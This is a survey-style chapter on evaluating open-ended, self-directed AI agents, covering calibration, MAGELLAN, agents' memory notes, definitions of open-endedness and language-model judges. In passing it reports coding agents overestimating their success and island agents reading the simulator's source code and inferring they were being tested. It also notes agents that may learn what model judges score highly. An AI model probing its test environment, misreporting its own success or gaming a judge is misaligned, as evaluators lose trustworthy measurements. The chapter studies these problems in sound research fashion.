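A test score shows whether an agent reached a goal, but not whether it could have predicted the result or which earlier experience it drew on. Some evidence about this can be found inside the agent. Many autotelic agents estimate their own chances of success to choose goals, and agents built on language models often keep written notes. Colas and colleagues call studying such evidence "opening the black-box". They suggest, for example, checking whether an agent proposes goals unlike any it has encountered.

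The agent's own estimates and notes are easy to collect, since it produces most of them anyway. But they can be wrong, and an agent that uses its estimates to decide what to practise also changes the competence it is estimating.

### Calibration

An agent's estimates are calibrated if they match how often it succeeds. For example, it should reach about 70 percent of the goals to which it gives a 70 percent chance. A calibrated agent may still be unable to tell easy goals from hard ones, an ability that researchers call discrimination. Suppose three agents each attempt 20 goals:

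| | Estimated chance of success | Successes | Average gap | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% on ten goals, 20% on ten others | 8 and 2 | 0 points | 0.80 |
| Agent B | 80% on ten goals, 20% on ten others | 5 and 0 | 25 points | 0.83 |
| Agent C | 50% on all twenty | 10 | 0 points | 0.50 |

The average gap is the difference between the estimates and the actual success rates. The discrimination score (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Agent C is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for choosing a goal. Agent B ranks its goals as well as A does but is overconfident, so anyone who used its estimates in place of a test would expect ten successes and get five.

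Language-model agents can be weak on both counts. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents how likely a fix written by another copy of the same model was to work. Over 100 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73 percent, but only 35 percent of the fixes worked. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77 percent when 22 percent worked, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 percent when 27 percent worked. The models' discrimination scores were between 0.51 and 0.58, hardly better than guessing.

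Correcting an agent's calibration does not improve its discrimination. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's estimates to fit the results, the average gap between the two fell from 42 points to 1. But this kind of rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can't help the agent tell good fixes from bad ones. An evaluator should therefore report both calibration and discrimination.

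A high discrimination score can also reflect task difficulty rather than self-knowledge. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) recorded agents' confidence at each step of household tasks in a text world. One agent's confidence had a discrimination score of 0.88 across different tasks but only 0.65 across attempts at the same task, so it mostly reflected which tasks were hard. For attempts at the same task, the number of steps taken so far scored higher, at 0.75, probably because failed attempts run longer.

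Poor calibration matters more when an agent acts on its estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that, given their confidence, models decided roughly rationally whether to attempt a task, so their results depended mainly on how well calibrated that confidence was. An agent that chooses goals by learning progress is less affected. If its estimates are always 20 points too high, the error cancels when it subtracts an old estimate from a new one. It may therefore choose useful goals to practice even though its estimates would be misleading as test scores.

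### How MAGELLAN predicts its own success

MAGELLAN, a method by Gaven and colleagues, trains a language-model agent to predict its success on each goal. They built a text world for it called Little-Zoo, which has 25 kinds of things: six pieces of furniture, six plants, six herbivores, six carnivores and water. Each goal combines an instruction ("grasp" or "grow"), the thing to act on, and four things present in the scene, which gives $2 \times 25^5$, or about 20 million, goals.

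About 92 percent of these goals are impossible, but Gaven and colleagues reduced this to 80 percent in the sample they used because exploration would otherwise have been too slow. Recognizing that a goal is impossible often takes some knowledge of the world. To grow a lion, for example, the agent has to water a seed, feed the plant to a baby cow, and feed the grown cow to the baby lion, which takes at least ten actions. If the scene has no water, the agent can't grow the lion.

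The estimator reads the same description as the agent: the goal, the visible objects and what the agent is holding. A small language model turns this text into a list of numbers, and a small network turns those numbers into a probability of success $\hat{C}(g)$. Both learn from the agent's 5,000 most recent attempts. If $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, training reduces the average of

$$-\left[\,r\log \hat{C}(g) + (1-r)\log\left(1-\hat{C}(g)\right)\right]$$

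which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. With natural logarithms, an estimate of 0.9 costs about 0.1 if the agent succeeds and 2.3 if it fails.

MAGELLAN also keeps the last 100 versions of the estimator. It estimates learning progress on a goal by comparing the newest version's estimate with the oldest's. The agent practises goals in proportion to the absolute difference, apart from the 20 percent of choices that it eventually makes at random. Training the estimator on one goal shifts its estimates for goals with similar descriptions. If the agent learns to grow carrots, for example, its estimate for growing tomatoes should rise before it has tried to grow them.

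Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with four simpler ways of estimating competence:

| Method | Source of the estimate | Groups supplied by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Eval-ALP | Separate tests of every goal | No |
| EK-Eval-ALP | Separate tests of a sample from each group | Yes |
| Online-ALP | Practice results for each goal | No |
| EK-Online-ALP | Practice results pooled within each group | Yes |

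The five groups were grasping, growing plants, growing herbivores, growing carnivores, and all impossible goals. Putting the impossible goals in one group gives the agent a lot of information, since it would otherwise have to discover which goals can't be reached.

Testing every goal separately takes too many episodes. With 25,000 goals, trying each once per 1,000 training episodes would mean 25 test episodes for every training episode. Using the results from practice requires no extra episodes, but there are too few results for each goal. Over 500,000 episodes, an agent would practise each of the 25,000 goals only 20 times on average, while the record for each goal had room for 100 results.

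### How accurate were the predictions?

An estimator used to choose which goals an agent practises partly determines what the agent becomes good at. In their first experiment, Gaven and colleagues avoided this problem by using EK-Eval-ALP to choose the goals while the other methods only estimated competence. With 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 goals, MAGELLAN had a similar error to the methods that used expert-defined groups of goals, and MAGELLAN needed no extra test episodes. But the comparison used the average estimate for each group, so an estimator could look accurate even if it was too high on one goal and too low on another in the same group.

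They then let each method choose goals for its own agents over 500,000 episodes, and compared its predictions with the agents' success on goals they had never practised. The errors below are averages over the whole of training, where 1 is the largest possible error:

| Unfamiliar goals | MAGELLAN | Online-ALP | EK-Online-ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
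| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Online-ALP has no data on unfamiliar goals and always predicts zero success on them. Its predictions for carnivores appear perfect because its agents never learned to grow them. An agent that always fails and predicts failure has no prediction error, so these errors mean little without the success rates.

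MAGELLAN and EK-Online-ALP both overestimated how well their agents would grow unfamiliar carnivores, although the agents had learned to grow the ones they practised on. The estimates were therefore least reliable for the hardest skill, where an evaluator would most want to avoid long tests. The averages also leave out impossible goals, which were four-fifths of the sample.

The estimator's internal representation gives some idea of what it had learned. Before training, a map of the goals showed no discernible order. After training, goals the agent could reach were close together, and impossible goals formed clusters, partly according to what was missing, such as water. This suggests that the estimator had learned some of the rules of the world. When Gaven and colleagues froze the language model so that it could not reorganize its representation of the goals, agents got no further than growing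 plants.

### When the goals change

Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the practice goals with unfamiliar ones at ten points during one agent's training. From each point, they continued training for 50,000 episodes with MAGELLAN, Online-ALP, EK-Online-ALP or random choice, repeating each continuation eight times.

After 50,000 episodes, the agent could grasp objects and grow plants but was making no progress on anything else. MAGELLAN had no advantage here because there was no progress to detect. EK-Online-ALP found the next learnable goals faster because, when it explores at random, it first picks one of five groups of goals. It therefore tries to grow a carnivore one time in five, compared with one time in a thousand when choosing randomly among individual goals.

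After 150,000 episodes, the agent was just learning to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN kept practising the new carnivore goals as it had the old ones, so it did about as well as EK-Online-ALP and better than Online-ALP and random choice. When the goals changed late in training, agents using either of those last two methods lost some of their existing skill and did not recover it within the 50,000 episodes. But all the new goals belonged to familiar categories, so the experiment does not show how MAGELLAN would perform on a new kind of goal.

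### Estimates that steer the training

The order in which an agent masters its goals is another kind of internal evidence. MAGELLAN's agents learned to grasp first, then to grow plants, herbivores and carnivores. Any method of choosing goals would almost certainly have produced this order, because growing each kind of animal requires the skill before it and the harder goals were rarer. The timing is more informative. MAGELLAN's agents began to practise growing herbivores soon after they turned to plants, whereas Online-ALP's agents mostly chose goals they had already met and got stuck on one category before moving to the next. Among the methods without expert groups, only MAGELLAN produced agents that reached 90 percent success in every category.

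An agent's estimates can also keep it from learning. In one variant of MAGELLAN, the policy and the estimator shared trainable weights. Its agents never mastered growing carnivores, and the estimator grouped these goals with the impossible ones. This correctly reflected what the agents could do at the time, but while an estimate stays at zero, the agent practises the goal only when it picks it at random. For carnivores, that happens once in 5,000 episodes, or about 100 times in the whole run.

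We can't tell from the estimates whether the agents neglected carnivores because they were failing, or kept failing because they neglected them. An evaluator could copy the agent and have the copy practise some of the goals it rates as hopeless. If the copy improves, the low estimates reflected a lack of practice.

### What agents choose to do over time

MAGELLAN's agents choose goals from a list that researchers wrote. When an agent can do anything it can describe, its choices are worth studying. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six language models three times each for ten cycles, and gave them a memory and a way to message an operator. Szeider told the models in the prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set up projects, such as designing an algorithm inspired by ants. In four it ran experiments on itself,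 and in seven it wrote about its own nature.

The choice depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 each produced projects in all three runs, while all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to the agent's own nature. But Szeider used settings that leave little randomness in a model's output, so three similar runs are weaker evidence of a stable preference than they would be with more randomness.

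An agent's plans are also a poor substitute for observing what it does. One Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to write to the operator, but it read its own notes instead. For the following cycle, it predicted more vaguely that it would use its memory in some way, which would be harder to get wrong.

In Cloos and colleagues' island experiment, thirteen agents started from identical conditions but spent their thirty hours very differently. To compare them, the researchers had a language model divide each agent's transcript into stretches of at least five minutes and label each from a fixed list of 25 activities, such as "tower", "juggling" or "drawing". Agent 9 climbed, built, experimented and invented sports, while Agent 12 spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground.

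Using a fixed list of activity labels makes agents comparable but limits how much variety can be measured. Agent 12 made a new figure in each of 25 consecutive hours, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat, and checked its notes for shapes it had not yet used. Most of these figures count as "drawing". A graph of distinct activities over time therefore levels off once an agent has used most of the labels, even if it is still inventing new things to do. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

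The prompt may also shape an agent's choices, though five agents with a shorter prompt and no file describing them as curious took up a similar range of activities. The model seemed to matter more. Agents built on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 recorded a much narrower range than those built on Claude Opus 4.7, although there were only five of each.

### Testing what the island agents learned

The language model's weights did not change during the thirty hours, so anything the agents learned had to be in their files. Each agent had a log of past events and a file for knowledge and techniques, and it could add other notes and programs. Five minutes before each hourly reset, the agent received a prompt to update its memory.

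Cloos and colleagues then gave each of the thirteen agents four goals and allowed one hour on a fresh island for each goal. Thirteen otherwise identical agents with empty memories attempted the same goals. Two of the goals involve the Spire, the highest point on the island.

| Goal | After thirty hours | Empty memory |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
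| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The agents did not know these goals in advance, so this tests transfer as well as their notes. The difference on the first goal, 8 against 2, is large but not conclusive by itself, because a gap at least that wide would occur about 4 percent of the time if experience made no difference.

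The island's twelve cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers. To build more, an agent must know that the rock creates new cubes when it hits something hard enough. One agent with an empty memory first reported that two towers were the maximum, then noticed a new cube near the rock, threw the rock repeatedly and built five towers. An hour is therefore long enough to discover some techniques from scratch, which makes the advantage of experience look smaller. This may explain why the two groups did equally well on the tallest tower.

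Experience sometimes hurt performance. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four cubes high, lower than any built by an agent with an empty memory.

### Erasing notes to see what they do

Comparing experienced and inexperienced agents does not show which notes mattered, so Cloos and colleagues chose three agents, erased every mention of one idea from each agent's memory, and compared each edited copy with its original. Each version attempted each of the four goals five times.

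| Agent | Erased idea | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throwing the rock hard creates cubes | Five-cube towers fell from six to two on average |
| 7 | Cubes stack better when thrown than when placed | The tallest tower got taller |
| 1 | A throw in mid-jump goes higher | Getting a cube onto the Spire took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds, but the agent put more objects there when it was allowed to climb |

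Agent 2's scores on the other three goals did not change. If erasing text had confused the agent in general, those scores would probably have dropped too. The edit therefore links one passage to one ability, which a test score alone can't do.

Agent 7's note was false. The agent also knew how to make extra cubes, so a shortage of material could not explain its poor towers. Erasing the false note improved its score, which suggests that the agent already had the ability and that its notes were hurting its performance. A low score from an agent like this is weak evidence about what the underlying model can do.

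Agent 1's note was true, but it helped with one goal and hurt with another. Without it, the agent apparently went back to carrying objects up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. A note's value, like an agent's competence, can therefore depend on which goals the agent will face.

### Why notes go wrong

A note that an agent has marked "verified" can still be false. The agents were instructed to mark which of their beliefs they had tested. Agent 12 marked as verified that jumping lifts it about two centimetres and is useless for climbing, and added that climbing was a dead end. Other agents regularly reached high platforms by jumping, but Agent 12 never reached one in its thirty hours or in the tests. A false note that discourages further attempts is hard to correct, because the agent stops collecting the evidence that would refute it.

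Some errors are easier to catch because the agent also records numbers. Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two cubes, and the program reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds, although a thrown cube takes about 2.6 seconds to come back down. The agent noticed the contradiction and worked out that the program had been grabbing each cube again just after releasing it. The same mistake probably accounted for most of an earlier run of ten cycles, which the agent had already celebrated with a monument. The agent then changed the timing and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

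The agent then corrected its file of techniques and added a new entry to the log. The old entry remained because agents were not allowed to delete log entries. An evaluator who counted recorded achievements would have counted the false one too.

A note can also describe a real effect and explain it wrongly. One agent concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because its shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage, but the simulator has no air. The agent had compared unlike measurements. Agent 1 tested its explanation more carefully. When a cube it threw in mid-jump rose higher than expected, it suspected that the cube had inherited the speed of the agent's body, and predicted that a throw while falling would not rise as high as one from a standstill. The falling throw reached a height of 16.3, against 19.6 from a standstill and 32.2 on the way up. The simulator's code confirms the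 explanation, although the researchers had not known about this effect.

Even an accurate observation can produce a bad lesson if the outcome was due to chance. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) describes a way to isolate this effect. The experimenters script a decision of known quality and assign its outcome at random, and a model writes a lesson from the result. Copies of the model then face the next decision with the same evidence and differ only in the lesson they have read, so any difference in their choices must come from the lesson.

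Missing notes can mislead too. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* repeated tasks, which looked like a preference but was partly due to gaps in its memory. On the island, Cloos and colleagues could check the agents' notes against their recorded positions. Eight agents wrote that they had climbed the Spire, and all eight had.

Notes may also reflect what an agent has worked out about the test. In early trials, some agents read the island's source code, and some inferred from the names of surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing about what was being tested. Cloos and colleagues then restricted the agents' access to their own files and the island.

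### What an edit can establish

An agent may do worse after losing a note even if the note's content wasn't helping. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of several kinds of language-model agent. This experience was stored either as full records of earlier attempts or as short summaries and lessons. Removing or replacing the full records usually made the agents perform much worse. One system that stored only lessons also did worse on web tasks without them. But when the researchers replaced the lessons with irrelevant text or strings of symbols, performance hardly fell and sometimes rose slightly.

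Any text in the right place apparently helped, whatever it said. A deletion test should therefore include at least one control, such as replacing the note with irrelevant text of the same length or erasing an unrelated note. The island edits have a partial control, because Agent 2 lost only the ability the erased passage described. The result also suggests that specific instructions are more useful than general advice. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the lessons their agents ignored were vague, whereas the island notes described particular techniques, often with coordinates and timings.

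The table of edits may make the island results look more certain than they are. Because the researchers selected the three agents, the edits show that notes can have these effects, but not how often they do. The five runs of Agent 2 all test the same history, so they can't show what would happen to another agent that had learned the same technique. With five runs on each side, the statistical test detects a difference only if the two sets of scores hardly overlap, so a moderate effect on the other goals could have been reported as "no change".

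Testing every note this way would take far too long. Each edit on the island required 20 one-hour runs, plus 20 for the unedited agent, and the agents' files kept growing throughout the thirty hours. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) applies a similar comparison to individual lessons, running the agent with and without each one on several groups of cases, including tasks the agent had already solved. A lesson that helped only on the task it came from did not pass, because it could still do harm elsewhere.

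Erasing one note at a time can also miss the effect of notes that duplicate each other. If an agent has recorded the same technique in its notes and in a program, deleting either copy may change nothing, even though the agent would fail if both were deleted. An evaluator who finds no effect should search the other files for the same idea before concluding that the agent never used it. Cloos and colleagues, for example, erased every mention from both memory files.

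## Who decides whether the goals were worth pursuing?

An agent can master thousands of goals that nobody cares about. It could learn to kick a ball to one spot in a net, then to a spot a centimetre to the left, and so on across the net. Each spot is a distinct goal on which the agent can make real progress, so a count of mastered goals would keep rising. An agent that learned to kick, climb and build would have a much lower count. Someone has to judge which goals were worth practising in order to prefer the second agent.

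### Letting people judge

The same problem came up earlier in work on open-ended evolution, which tries to build simulated evolution that never stops producing new forms. According to the survey by Colas and colleagues, Stanley and Soros argued in 2016 that subjectivity has a role in evaluating such systems. Colas and colleagues take the same view of autotelic agents. Researchers want these agents to produce more and more behaviour that people find interesting, so people have to judge it.

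The survey recommends looking for what each agent is good at, which means adapting the test to the agent. The island agent mostly laid out pictures with cubes, so a tower-building contest wouldn't test what it does best. An evaluator could instead ask it for a figure it has never made, then for harder ones until it fails.

This kind of probing can reveal abilities that a fixed test would miss, but it is a poor way to rank agents. The evaluator chooses the test after seeing what the agent is good at, which makes a good result likely. An agent may also seem more capable only because its evaluator spent longer testing it. As with held-out goals, using several independent evaluators would show how much the result depends on who chose the test, provided they all spend the same time on each agent.

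### New to whom?

Other researchers have tried to define open-endedness precisely while still leaving room for a point of view. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, start from a process that produces "tokens" over time, which may be goals, behaviours or anything else. The process is open-ended to an observer if

$$\forall t\;\; \exists t' > t : \text{ some token produced at } t' \text{ is new to the observer}$$

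However long an open-ended process has been running, it will eventually produce something new to the observer. The observer can be a person or a program that measures novelty. The process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct tokens.

Sigaud and colleagues point out that trivial processes can meet this definition. An agent that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then 2, then 3 never runs out of new goals. Neither does an agent that keeps aiming for speeds closer to its top speed without reaching it. One way to exclude such cases is to assume an observer who accepts only "interestingly new" goals, but this leaves open what makes a goal interesting. Another is to require new kinds of goals as well as new goals of the same kind, though the new kinds may be trivial too. The definition also doesn't require the agent to get better at anything, which Sigaud and colleagues consider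 its main limitation.

Nobody can watch an agent forever, so one proposal is to plot the number of new goals over time and extrapolate. The agent counts as open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even as slowly as a logarithm, but not if it levels off. These two cases can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent finds 100 goals by hour 10, 200 by hour 100 and 300 by hour 1,000. Someone who stopped watching at hour 200 would have seen only about 30 new goals in the last 100 hours, and could easily conclude that the curve was leveling off.

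### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define novelty in terms of prediction. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as pictures, policies or descriptions of what an agent did. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time $t$ tries to predict the one at a later time $T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is novel if

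$$\forall t,\; \forall T > t,\; \exists T' > T : \; \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and learnable if

$$\forall T,\; \forall t < T,\; \forall t' \text{ with } t < t' < T : \; \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the artifacts. Novelty means that, for an observer who stops learning at time $t$, a less predictable artifact always lies further ahead. Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended to an observer if and only if it is both. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but could not learn from them, a superintelligent alien could understand them but might not find them novel, and a student of aerospace engineering would find them both novel and learnable.

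To compare the two definitions, suppose an agent in a video game shows an observer one result a day:

| What the observer sees | Sigaud and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more piece of wood each day | Open-ended if every larger number counts as new | Depends on how the observer predicts |
| Random pictures from a TV | Open-ended in practice if every unseen picture counts as new | Not novel |
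| Random pictures from a TV that often switches to an unrelated source | The same | Novel but not learnable |
| Inventions that build on earlier ones | Open-ended if new ones keep coming | Open-ended if they also become harder to foresee and earlier ones help to predict later ones |

An observer of the random TV can learn how often each kind of picture appears. After that, next year's picture is no harder to predict than tomorrow's, so the TV isn't novel. A TV that keeps switching to unrelated sources of noise continues to surprise the observer, but watching the old channels doesn't help predict the next one. A demanding observer could also reject both TVs under Sigaud and colleagues' definition, but would have to supply their own reason.

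The wood is a harder case for Hughes and colleagues' definition. An observer who spots the pattern predicts every number correctly and finds no novelty. A second observer always expects to see the latest number again, and its loss is the size of the error. On day 10, this observer predicts 10 for every future day, which is wrong by 10 for day 20 and by 20 for day 30, so the sequence is novel. On day 15, the error for day 20 has fallen to 5, so the sequence is also learnable. Under the definition, the dullest agent in the table is therefore open-ended to the second observer.

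Hughes and colleagues let an observer decide what is interesting by choosing a loss, which specifies the features of the artifacts worth predicting. A student reading a research paper, for example, attends to the method and ignores the font. The choice is subjective, but the observer has to make it before seeing the system. Otherwise, the observer could ignore what the system produced and judge something else. Once the observer and the loss are fixed, anyone can test whether a system is open-ended by measuring how well the observer predicts its artifacts. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree.

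An evaluator could show people the first ten hours of an agent's life and ask them to predict the eleventh and the thirtieth, then repeat the test with people who have seen twenty hours. Real data would rarely satisfy the strict inequalities, so Hughes and colleagues also suggest a weaker version of learnability, in which more experience only rarely makes predictions worse. They also allow for systems that are open-ended for a limited time. AdA, an agent trained on a wide range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before novelty began to level off.

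A system can be open-ended in this sense and still have large gaps in its abilities. Hughes and colleagues count Go programs that learn by playing against themselves as open-ended to human players. But other researchers found strategies that beat such programs and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

### Language models as judges of interest

An agent may propose thousands of goals, more than people can comfortably rate. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to rate them instead, reasoning that it has learned from human writing what people find interesting or boring. They tested the idea in a version of the survival game Crafter with the survival part removed. They treated 15 of the game's achievements as interesting, then added 90 boring tasks, mostly repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks that they assumed the agent would always fail.

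The agent first weighted tasks by learning progress. The language model GPT-3 then predicted, from a list of what the agent could already do well, which other tasks people would find interesting. If GPT-3 classified a task as boring, the agent multiplied that task's weight by 0.001. If the agent were making equal progress on all 105 learnable tasks, it would spend 86 percent of its practice on the boring ones without GPT-3's predictions and 0.6 percent with them.

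Zhang and colleagues counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 percent of the time. The medians over ten runs were:

| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 of 15 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 of 15 |
| By learning progress and the model's judgement | 82 | 14 of 15 |

With learning progress alone, the agent learned 55 tasks, but most of them were repeats. The agent with the judge learned more of the boring tasks too, although it hardly practised them, presumably because an agent that can make one pickaxe can also make a second. Replacing GPT-3 as the judge with an idealized one that the researchers had built made almost no difference.

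This is good evidence that avoiding repetition helps an agent learn, but weaker evidence that GPT-3 shares human taste. The researchers decided which tasks were interesting, and the prompt included examples of how to choose. The model also handled two other kinds of boring task, those that combined interesting tasks and those that restated the same task in different words. But recognizing that "gather wood" repeats "collect wood" is much easier than deciding whether a bridge is more interesting than a tunnel.

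In a second experiment, GPT-4 proposed new tasks in a simulated kitchen and wrote the code to check them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 for an agent that chose tasks by learning progress and 0 for one that chose at random. However, those two agents chose from randomly generated tasks with up to ten stages, which Zhang and colleagues describe as often too difficult, while GPT-4 suggested tasks like picking up a knife or finding the coffee machine. The result shows that GPT-4 can propose tasks an agent is ready to learn, but learning more tasks doesn't mean the tasks were more interesting.

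*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gave language models more control. One model proposes a task for a simulated robot, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and another writes the code for the world and the reward. A language model then compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive, and the system discards it if the model finds it uninteresting. This check makes sense because the proposing model sees only a small part of the archive, and models are often better at evaluating ideas than at producing them. It can catch accidental repeats, but it is less likely to correct for preferences that the proposing and judging models share.

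### Comparing model judges with people

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) compared its language-model judge with people more directly. Its agent, ValuePlanner, lives in a simulated house and chooses its own goals according to weights on seven values, such as achievement, pleasure and looking after the home. The judge scores how much the agent's behaviour served each value. In one study, 13 people saw pairs of behaviour records from different agents in the same situation and chose the better one, both overall and for each value. The paper reports a strong correlation between their choices and the judge's scores.

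The study used 20 comparisons, repeated five times. Repetition makes the verdict on each pair more reliable but doesn't add new behaviour to judge. If the model and the people had agreed on 16 of the 20 pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent.

In the other study, people watched 16 of ValuePlanner's behaviour records without knowing the agent's weights and guessed how it ranked the seven values. Their guesses were clearly better than random rankings. This shows that the agent's behaviour expressed the values it had been given, but not that its goals were worthwhile, since an agent can make its preference for tidiness obvious through pointless tidying.

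Simple percentages of agreement can also flatter a judge. With the 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks in OMNI, a judge that called everything boring would agree with the researchers 86 percent of the time without finding a single interesting task. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. For the judge that finds everything boring, both are 86 percent and kappa is 0. An evaluator should also report how well people agree with each other. If two people agree on only 70 percent of goals, a model that agrees with each of them 70 percent of the time is doing as well as a person.

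### A taste for the human

Judges tend to favour what people already do. OMNI uses a language model to predict what people would find interesting, so in that case the preference is deliberate. It is also reasonable if people will use the agent. Hughes and colleagues also give human observers priority, though their definition allows for other observers.

The preference becomes a problem when a judge has to recognize the value of something unfamiliar. Hughes and colleagues build on Stanley and Lehman's argument that some discoveries depend on earlier steps that look nothing like the final result. On the island, throwing cubes in mid-jump might have looked like idle play, but it later let one agent land a cube on the highest point in a minute. An evaluator can partly allow for this by rating goals twice, once when the agent chooses them and again after seeing what they led to. In *Beyond Open-Endedness*,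 Lehman and Stanley (2012) proposed measuring how impressive a system's products are. It could be useful for raters to score this separately, since a familiar goal may still take great skill to reach.

### Fluent words and actual deeds

A model that judges an agent by its transcript may give higher scores for good writing. Cloos and colleagues took some precautions when they used a language model to rate how playful their island agents were. The judge compared three runs at a time, one from each of three Claude models, with the models' names removed. It scored each episode from 0 to 100 on four signs of play, such as make-believe and inventing rules. Examples of ordinary human play anchored the scale. Agents built on the most capable model, Opus, scored about five times as high on each sign as those built on the least capable, Haiku.

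Fixed reference points keep a judge from grading each run only against the others. Removing names prevents the judge from favouring a model because of its reputation, but the judge may still recognise a more capable model by its style. The fivefold gap is also hard to interpret because each agent's score is the sum of its episode ratings. Ten episodes rated 20 earn as much as two rated 100, so an agent can score high by doing many mildly playful things, or by describing its activities so that the judge counts more of them.

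Checking the agent's words against a record of the world removes some of this advantage. The island's recorded positions can show that a claim about a tower is false, but not whether an activity was make-believe. One agent arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at four o'clock, went to stand where the hour hand should be. The positions alone show only an agent standing inside a ring of blocks. An evaluator could have one judge score the recorded movements and another score the movements together with the transcript. The difference between the two scores would show how much depends on the agent's own account, though some of that account is real evidence of what it was trying to do.

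### When the proposer and the judge think alike

In ValuePlanner, language models propose the goals, criticize them and score the resulting behaviour. The critic is instructed to raise the same value score that the evaluator later measures. The agent averaged 12.4 points without the critic, 14.6 with two rounds of criticism and 17.1 with four. The best competing method scored 11.9. The plans may have improved, but the scores would show the same pattern if the agent had only learned what language models score highly.

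Two other measures in the paper help to separate these explanations. ValuePlanner used about 16 types of action, while the other methods used at most 11, so its high score did not come from repeating one action. However, its behaviour matched its assigned values no better than theirs did. Its alignment score, also from a language model, was 0.80, and theirs ranged from 0.75 to 0.81. The main score also failed to capture the coherence that the researchers cared about. A version of ValuePlanner that never revised its plan along the way scored slightly higher, at 18.3, but they preferred the full version because they considered its behaviour more coherent.

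Zhang and colleagues expect any model that judges how interesting goals are to develop faults once an agent is trained to score well on it. They propose correcting the model with fresh human ratings as often as necessary. Using a different model to evaluate the agent than the one that guided its practice would also help, but models trained on much the same text may favour the same goals. The human ratings should include goals that the model rejected, because the agent hardly ever practises those and its results won't show whether the model was wrong to reject them.

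## How should scores be combined and agents compared?

Testing an agent on many goals over several training runs produces many scores. To compare two agents, an evaluator has to reduce each agent's scores to a few figures, and the choice of method can affect which agent looks better.

### What an average hides

Suppose agent A always succeeds at two tasks out of four and never at the other two, while agent B succeeds half the time at all four. Both have an average success rate of 50 percent. A is the better choice for someone who needs one of its two successful tasks done reliably, while B is better for someone who doesn't know which task will come up but can let the agent try several times.

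Averaging over impossible goals shrinks the differences between agents' scores. Four-fifths of the goals in Gaven and colleagues' Little-Zoo sample were impossible, so a perfect agent would average 20 percent. An agent that went from reaching half of the possible goals to all of them would gain only 10 percentage points.

For the survival game Crafter, Hafner combined the success rates on the 22 achievements in a way that favours breadth. If $s_i$ is the success rate on achievement $i$ in percent, and $N$ is the number of achievements, the Crafter score is

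$$S = e^{m} - 1, \qquad m = \frac{\ln(1+s_1) + \dots + \ln(1+s_N)}{N}$$

For agent A, $\ln(1+s_i)$ is 4.615 for the two mastered tasks and 0 for the others. The average $m$ over all the tasks is 2.308, and $e^{2.308} - 1$ is about 9.05.

| | Success rates | Average | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 9.05% |
| Agent B | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |

The Crafter score gives more weight to a percentage point of success when the agent rarely succeeds, while a plain average weights every point equally. With 22 achievements, going from 0 to 1 percent success on one of them raises $1+S$ by 3.2 percent, while going from 90 to 95 percent raises it by 0.24 percent. Hafner wanted this because collecting a diamond for the first time is a bigger step than collecting wood slightly more often. He also thought it suited agents without an external reward, which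 may try something a few times and then move on.

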